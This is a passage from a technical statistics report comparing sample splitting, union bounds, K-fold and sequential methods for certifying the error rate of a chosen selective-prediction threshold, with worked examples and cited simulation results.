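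Sample splitting's guarantee is also stronger in one respect, because it holds separately for each threshold the operator might choose. A simultaneous band limits the failure probability over all samples together, so its failures can be concentrated among the samples that lead to an unusual choice. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a contest in which one candidate was truly better than the rest. Union-bound intervals with a nominal level of 90% contained the winner's true value in 98.3% of all data sets, but in only 81.1% of those where the wrong candidate won.

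The two parts must be independent. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) notes that splitting correlated observations into alternating halves does not control the error rate. If a patient contributes several scans, they should therefore all go into the same part.

### What half the data costs

Halving the data multiplies Hoeffding's margin, √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), by √2. A union bound over K thresholds keeps all the data but replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ), which multiplies the margin by

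√(1 + ln K / ln(1/δ)).

The two factors are equal when ln K = ln(1/δ), so K = 1/δ. At δ = 5%, splitting gives the narrower margin if the list has more than 20 thresholds. At δ = 0.1%, splitting gives the narrower margin only if the list has more than 1,000, because a union bound widens the margin proportionally less when δ is small.

If a share s of the data goes to the certifying part, the margin grows by a factor of 1/√s, and the tie moves to

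K = (1/δ)^((1 − s)/s).

For δ = 5%, that is 400 thresholds when a third of the data is used to certify, between four and five when two thirds is, and about two when 80% is. Using a large part to certify therefore loosens the bound only slightly, but leaves few cases for drawing the curve.

With exact bounds, splitting the sample in half usually ties with a union bound at fewer than 20 thresholds. When errors are plentiful, the exact margin for one threshold is about 1.64 standard errors. Halving the data multiplies this by √2, giving 2.33, which is also the margin for a failure probability of 1%, or δ/5, so the tie is at five thresholds. Hoeffding's inequality gives a tie at 20 because its margin for a single threshold is too wide to begin with, so a union bound widens it proportionally less. With no errors, the exact tie returns to 20. Certifying a 5% budget then takes 59 error-free cases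 in the certifying half, or 118 in total, while a union bound over 20 thresholds takes 117.

The running example falls in between. The table assumes the certifying half has exactly half the full sample's kept cases and errors. Each split bound is valid only if the operator chose its row beforehand.

| Coverage | Errors / kept cases, certifying half | Split bound | Union bound, 5 thresholds | Union bound, 20 thresholds |
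|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 / 200 | 3.83% | 3.60% | 4.12% |
| 60% | 7 / 300 | 4.34% | 4.20% | 4.64% |
| 80% | 18 / 400 | 6.60% | 6.51% | 6.96% |
| 100% | 40 / 500 | 10.29% | 10.22% | 10.70% |

In these rows, splitting the data and keeping it together perform equally well at somewhere between about six and nine thresholds. An operator who can manage with only five thresholds should therefore keep the data together, while one who wants to test every observed score should probably split. In Zhou and Wang's simulation, where the union bound needed 149 error-free cases out of 200, a certifying half of 100 would need only 45.

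The advantage of splitting grows with the number of candidates. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) compares splitting with methods that use all the data both to select and to estimate. The estimation error for the selected candidate shrinks as 1/√n with splitting and more slowly without it. But splitting makes the selection less accurate, because it leaves less data for choosing.

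### Choosing a threshold that will pass

With a split, the operator has to predict which threshold will pass and has nothing to deploy if the prediction is wrong, whereas a band shows which thresholds pass before the operator commits to one.

Suppose the true selective risks equal the estimates in the running example. At 60% coverage, the threshold passes if the certifying half has at most 8 errors among its 300 kept cases. The expected number is 7, so certification fails about 27% of the time, even though the true risk is less than half the budget. With all 1,000 cases, the same threshold would pass about 95% of the time if it were the only one tested, 83% with a union bound over five thresholds, and 67% with a union bound over 20. If the band fails at 60% coverage, the operator can fall back on 40% coverage.

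Choosing the threshold by raw error rate alone makes certification likely to fail. In the running example, this naive rule gives 80% coverage. Certification would then require at most 12 errors among the 400 kept cases in the certifying half, which would happen only about 9% of the time. The operator should instead choose a threshold with a good chance of passing, given the number of certifying cases.

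Choosing too cautiously also has a drawback. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) used a model to silence false alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm. They limited the share of real alarms among the silenced ones, which has the same form as selective risk. Each of the 15 runs had about 1,555 calibration alarms. They either used all of these with a union bound or chose a rule on one half and certified it on the other, keeping alarms from the same recording in the same half. The table shows how many runs produced a certificate with the budget and δ both set to 5%.

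| Candidate rules | All data, union bound | Split in half |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| 885 | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Much of the poor result from splitting here comes from an extra test that the validity argument doesn't require. A rule had to pass the union bound on the choosing half before it could go to the certifying half. When Syed and Yasaei let the choosing half also pick the list of candidates, which made the correction smaller, the number of certified runs rose from 1 to 8. In the other seven runs, no rule passed the test on the choosing half. All eight runs with a rule that passed were certified, which suggests that a looser test might have certified more. The improvement is exploratory, because they devised this method after seeing how poorly the list of 885 did. At a budget of 10%, the new method certified 10 runs, compared with 12 for the fixed list.

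If the operator also trains a confidence score on the choosing part, the score's risk-coverage curve there will look too good. The certificate remains valid, but the chosen threshold is more likely to fail certification. Dividing the choosing part again helps. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this for selective prediction, using one half of the planning data to build candidates and the other to select among them. Selecting on all the planning data, or by five-fold cross-fitting, did not improve on this split. The median change in coverage was zero and the average was slightly negative.

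Coverage on new cases may also differ from the coverage seen when choosing. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla make this point about splitting for prediction sets: an analyst might choose a level that gives an average of one answer per set, then find that new sets are a little larger. For a threshold with 60% coverage in a choosing half of 500 cases, the standard error of coverage is 2.2 percentage points. Unlabelled cases can reduce this error.

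### When the result depends on the split

Two operators with the same 1,000 cases can reach opposite conclusions if they split them differently. If the 600 cases kept at 60% coverage contain 14 errors and each half gets 300 of those cases, about one random split in five puts nine or more errors in the certifying half, and the certificate fails. Redrawing the split until the certificate passes is another search, and it affects the guarantee in the same way as scanning the curve.

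A planned set of divisions avoids this. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, use one for privacy audits, which estimate how much a trained model reveals about its training data. An attack guesses whether a record was in the training set by comparing a score with a threshold, and auditors often report the threshold that exposes the largest leak. In simulations with a nominal failure probability of 5%, this uncorrected choice overstated the leak in up to 19.4% of audits. The K-fold method works as follows, with five folds:

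1. Divide the data into five equal parts.
2. Choose a threshold on one part and compute its bound on the other four, at δ/5.
3. Repeat with each part as the choosing part, and use whichever of the five results is best.

Each bound is valid for its own threshold, and a union bound over all five lets the operator choose among them at the end. In the running example, each threshold would be chosen on 200 cases and certified on 800. With 11 errors in 480 kept cases, the bound at 60% coverage is about 4.4%, close to the 4.34% from a single split. The operator gets five candidate thresholds instead of one, but each is chosen from a noisier curve.

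Dorseuil and colleagues repeated an earlier single-split audit with five folds, which raised the estimated leak by up to 40%. No valid method was best in every experiment, but five folds always came first or second, usually with less variation than a single split. They also warn that the auditor must choose the method before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is another selection.

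### Taking several candidates to the certifying part

A hybrid method uses the choosing part to shorten the list of candidates, then applies a union bound on the certifying part to those that remain. This gives the operator a fallback if one finalist fails, and the correction depends only on the number of finalists. *StepCOPS* (2026) uses this design to select language-model policies. It proposes a performance floor for each policy on one part of the data and tests the floors on an independent part with exact binomial tests and Holm's method. It selects the policy with the highest certified floor for deployment.

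At 60% coverage in the running example, a threshold with 7 errors in 300 kept cases still passes with three finalists, at a bound of 4.97%, but not with four. Even narrowing the choice to two finalists helps less than one might expect. The table gives approximate chances of success when the operator chooses the 40% and 60% thresholds as finalists, again assuming that the true risks equal the estimates.

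| How the operator uses δ | 60% threshold certified | At least one certified |
|---|---|---|
| All 5% on the 60% threshold | 73% | 73% |
| 2.5% on each | 60% | 75% |
| 3.5% on 60%, 1.5% on 40% | 73% | 81% |

Splitting the failure probability equally between two thresholds gains little because the kept sets are nested, so an unlucky certifying part tends to fail both. An unequal split does better because error counts are whole numbers. With 300 kept cases, allowing 8 errors at the first threshold uses a failure probability of only 3.4%, which leaves 1.5% for a second threshold without changing the first test. The operator has to fix these shares before seeing the certifying labels. A hybrid should help more when the finalists use different scores or models, because their errors overlap less.

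One can also apply ordered testing to the finalists, which needs no correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues learn a promising order on one part and test in that order on the other. *GoCo* (2026), which certifies gene-function predictions, proves that such a guarantee holds however the order is chosen on the first part, although that choice affects how many predictions are certified.

Using part of the data to shorten a long list of candidates does not always make up for having less data to certify the rest. *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) studies screening hypotheses on one part and applying a union bound to the survivors on the other. For very long lists, even the best division of the data gave no improvement over a plain union bound on the full sample. That comparison assumes that the list exists beforehand, so an operator who wants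 to invent candidates while looking at the curve cannot use the plain union bound.

### Using the certifying part again

If a threshold fails certification, the independence argument does not cover a slightly stricter one tested on the same certifying part, because the operator chooses it knowing something about the certifying labels. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes more generally that once an analyst has used a holdout set, later hypotheses tested on it depend on the earlier results. An operator who keeps trying thresholds until one passes has repeated the free scan on half the data.

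The operator can still plan a few retries, because the damage to the guarantee depends on how much the operator learns about the certifying labels. Suppose a colleague holds those labels and replies only "pass" or "fail", and the operator stops at the first pass. Each choice then depends only on the choosing part, the operator's own judgement and the number of failures so far. The thresholds for r planned attempts therefore form a list that is fixed without the certifying labels, and dividing δ among them gives a valid guarantee even if nobody wrote the list down. This argument is original to this report, but it uses only the union bound.

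Each of ten attempts at 0.5% would allow 5 errors in 300 kept cases, compared with 8 for a single attempt. If the colleague also reveals the error count, the operator could choose a different second threshold for each count, which makes the list of possible thresholds much longer.

Published methods for reusing a holdout set also limit what the analyst learns. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes two methods that place an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout data. The first, Thresholdout, compares an estimate from the training data with one from the holdout set. If they roughly agree, it returns the training estimate. Otherwise, it returns the holdout estimate with random noise added. Its guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one case can affect the answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*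 (2014) explains that this works over many questions because the protection still holds when the analyst combines answers or processes them further. The second method, SparseValidate, relies on the whole exchange having a short description, as a string of failures followed by one pass does.

These methods suit analysts with many questions. Giving each question its own fresh data would require a sample much larger than the number of questions, and *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* describes techniques that do substantially better. But according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. That paper proposes an alternative that returns only yes or no.

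Dividing δ is probably better for an operator with one threshold to certify, because noise large enough to hide a single case would matter a great deal when one error in 300 separates passing from failing.

### Certificates over time

An operator may also want to recheck a deployed threshold as new labelled cases arrive. If each check uses only new cases, each certificate is valid at the full δ. The operator needs to divide δ only to make the stronger claim that no certificate is ever false. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes that claim for a system that decides which training updates a language model should accept. Each change in the model or its checker starts a new stage, with fresh data and a share of δ fixed in advance. If no rule passes, the system accepts no updates until it has a new certificate. With five stages at 1% each, a threshold with 300 fresh kept cases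 could have at most 6 errors at each stage and still be certified. An operator who doesn't know how many stages there will be can use δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which never add up to more than δ.

Adding new cases to the old certifying part and recomputing the bound is different, because the looks share data. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, simulated this with 40 patient profiles whose true risk lay exactly on the threshold for referral. With ordinary 95% intervals, the chance that at least one wrongly excluded the threshold was 18.9% after one look and 76.2% over 20 looks. A union bound over all planned looks and profiles kept that chance at 0.4% to 0.5%, far below the nominal 5% because the estimates were strongly correlated.

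Foo and Chang's correction requires a fixed schedule of looks. For unrestricted monitoring, they point to confidence sequences, bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. The operator could then check after every new case, but the margin at any particular look would be wider.

Reuse is harder to control when several teams share one labelled data set. Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error*, point out that giving each team its own piece requires a central record of who has used which cases. Dividing the failure probability among teams also takes coordination. They propose that each team instead draw its own random subsample, which needs no central record and supports more analyses. This makes it less likely that many teams are wrong together, but it does not keep the chance of at least one false result below δ. A hospital group that wants every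 clinic's certificate to be true at once would still have to divide δ among the clinics.
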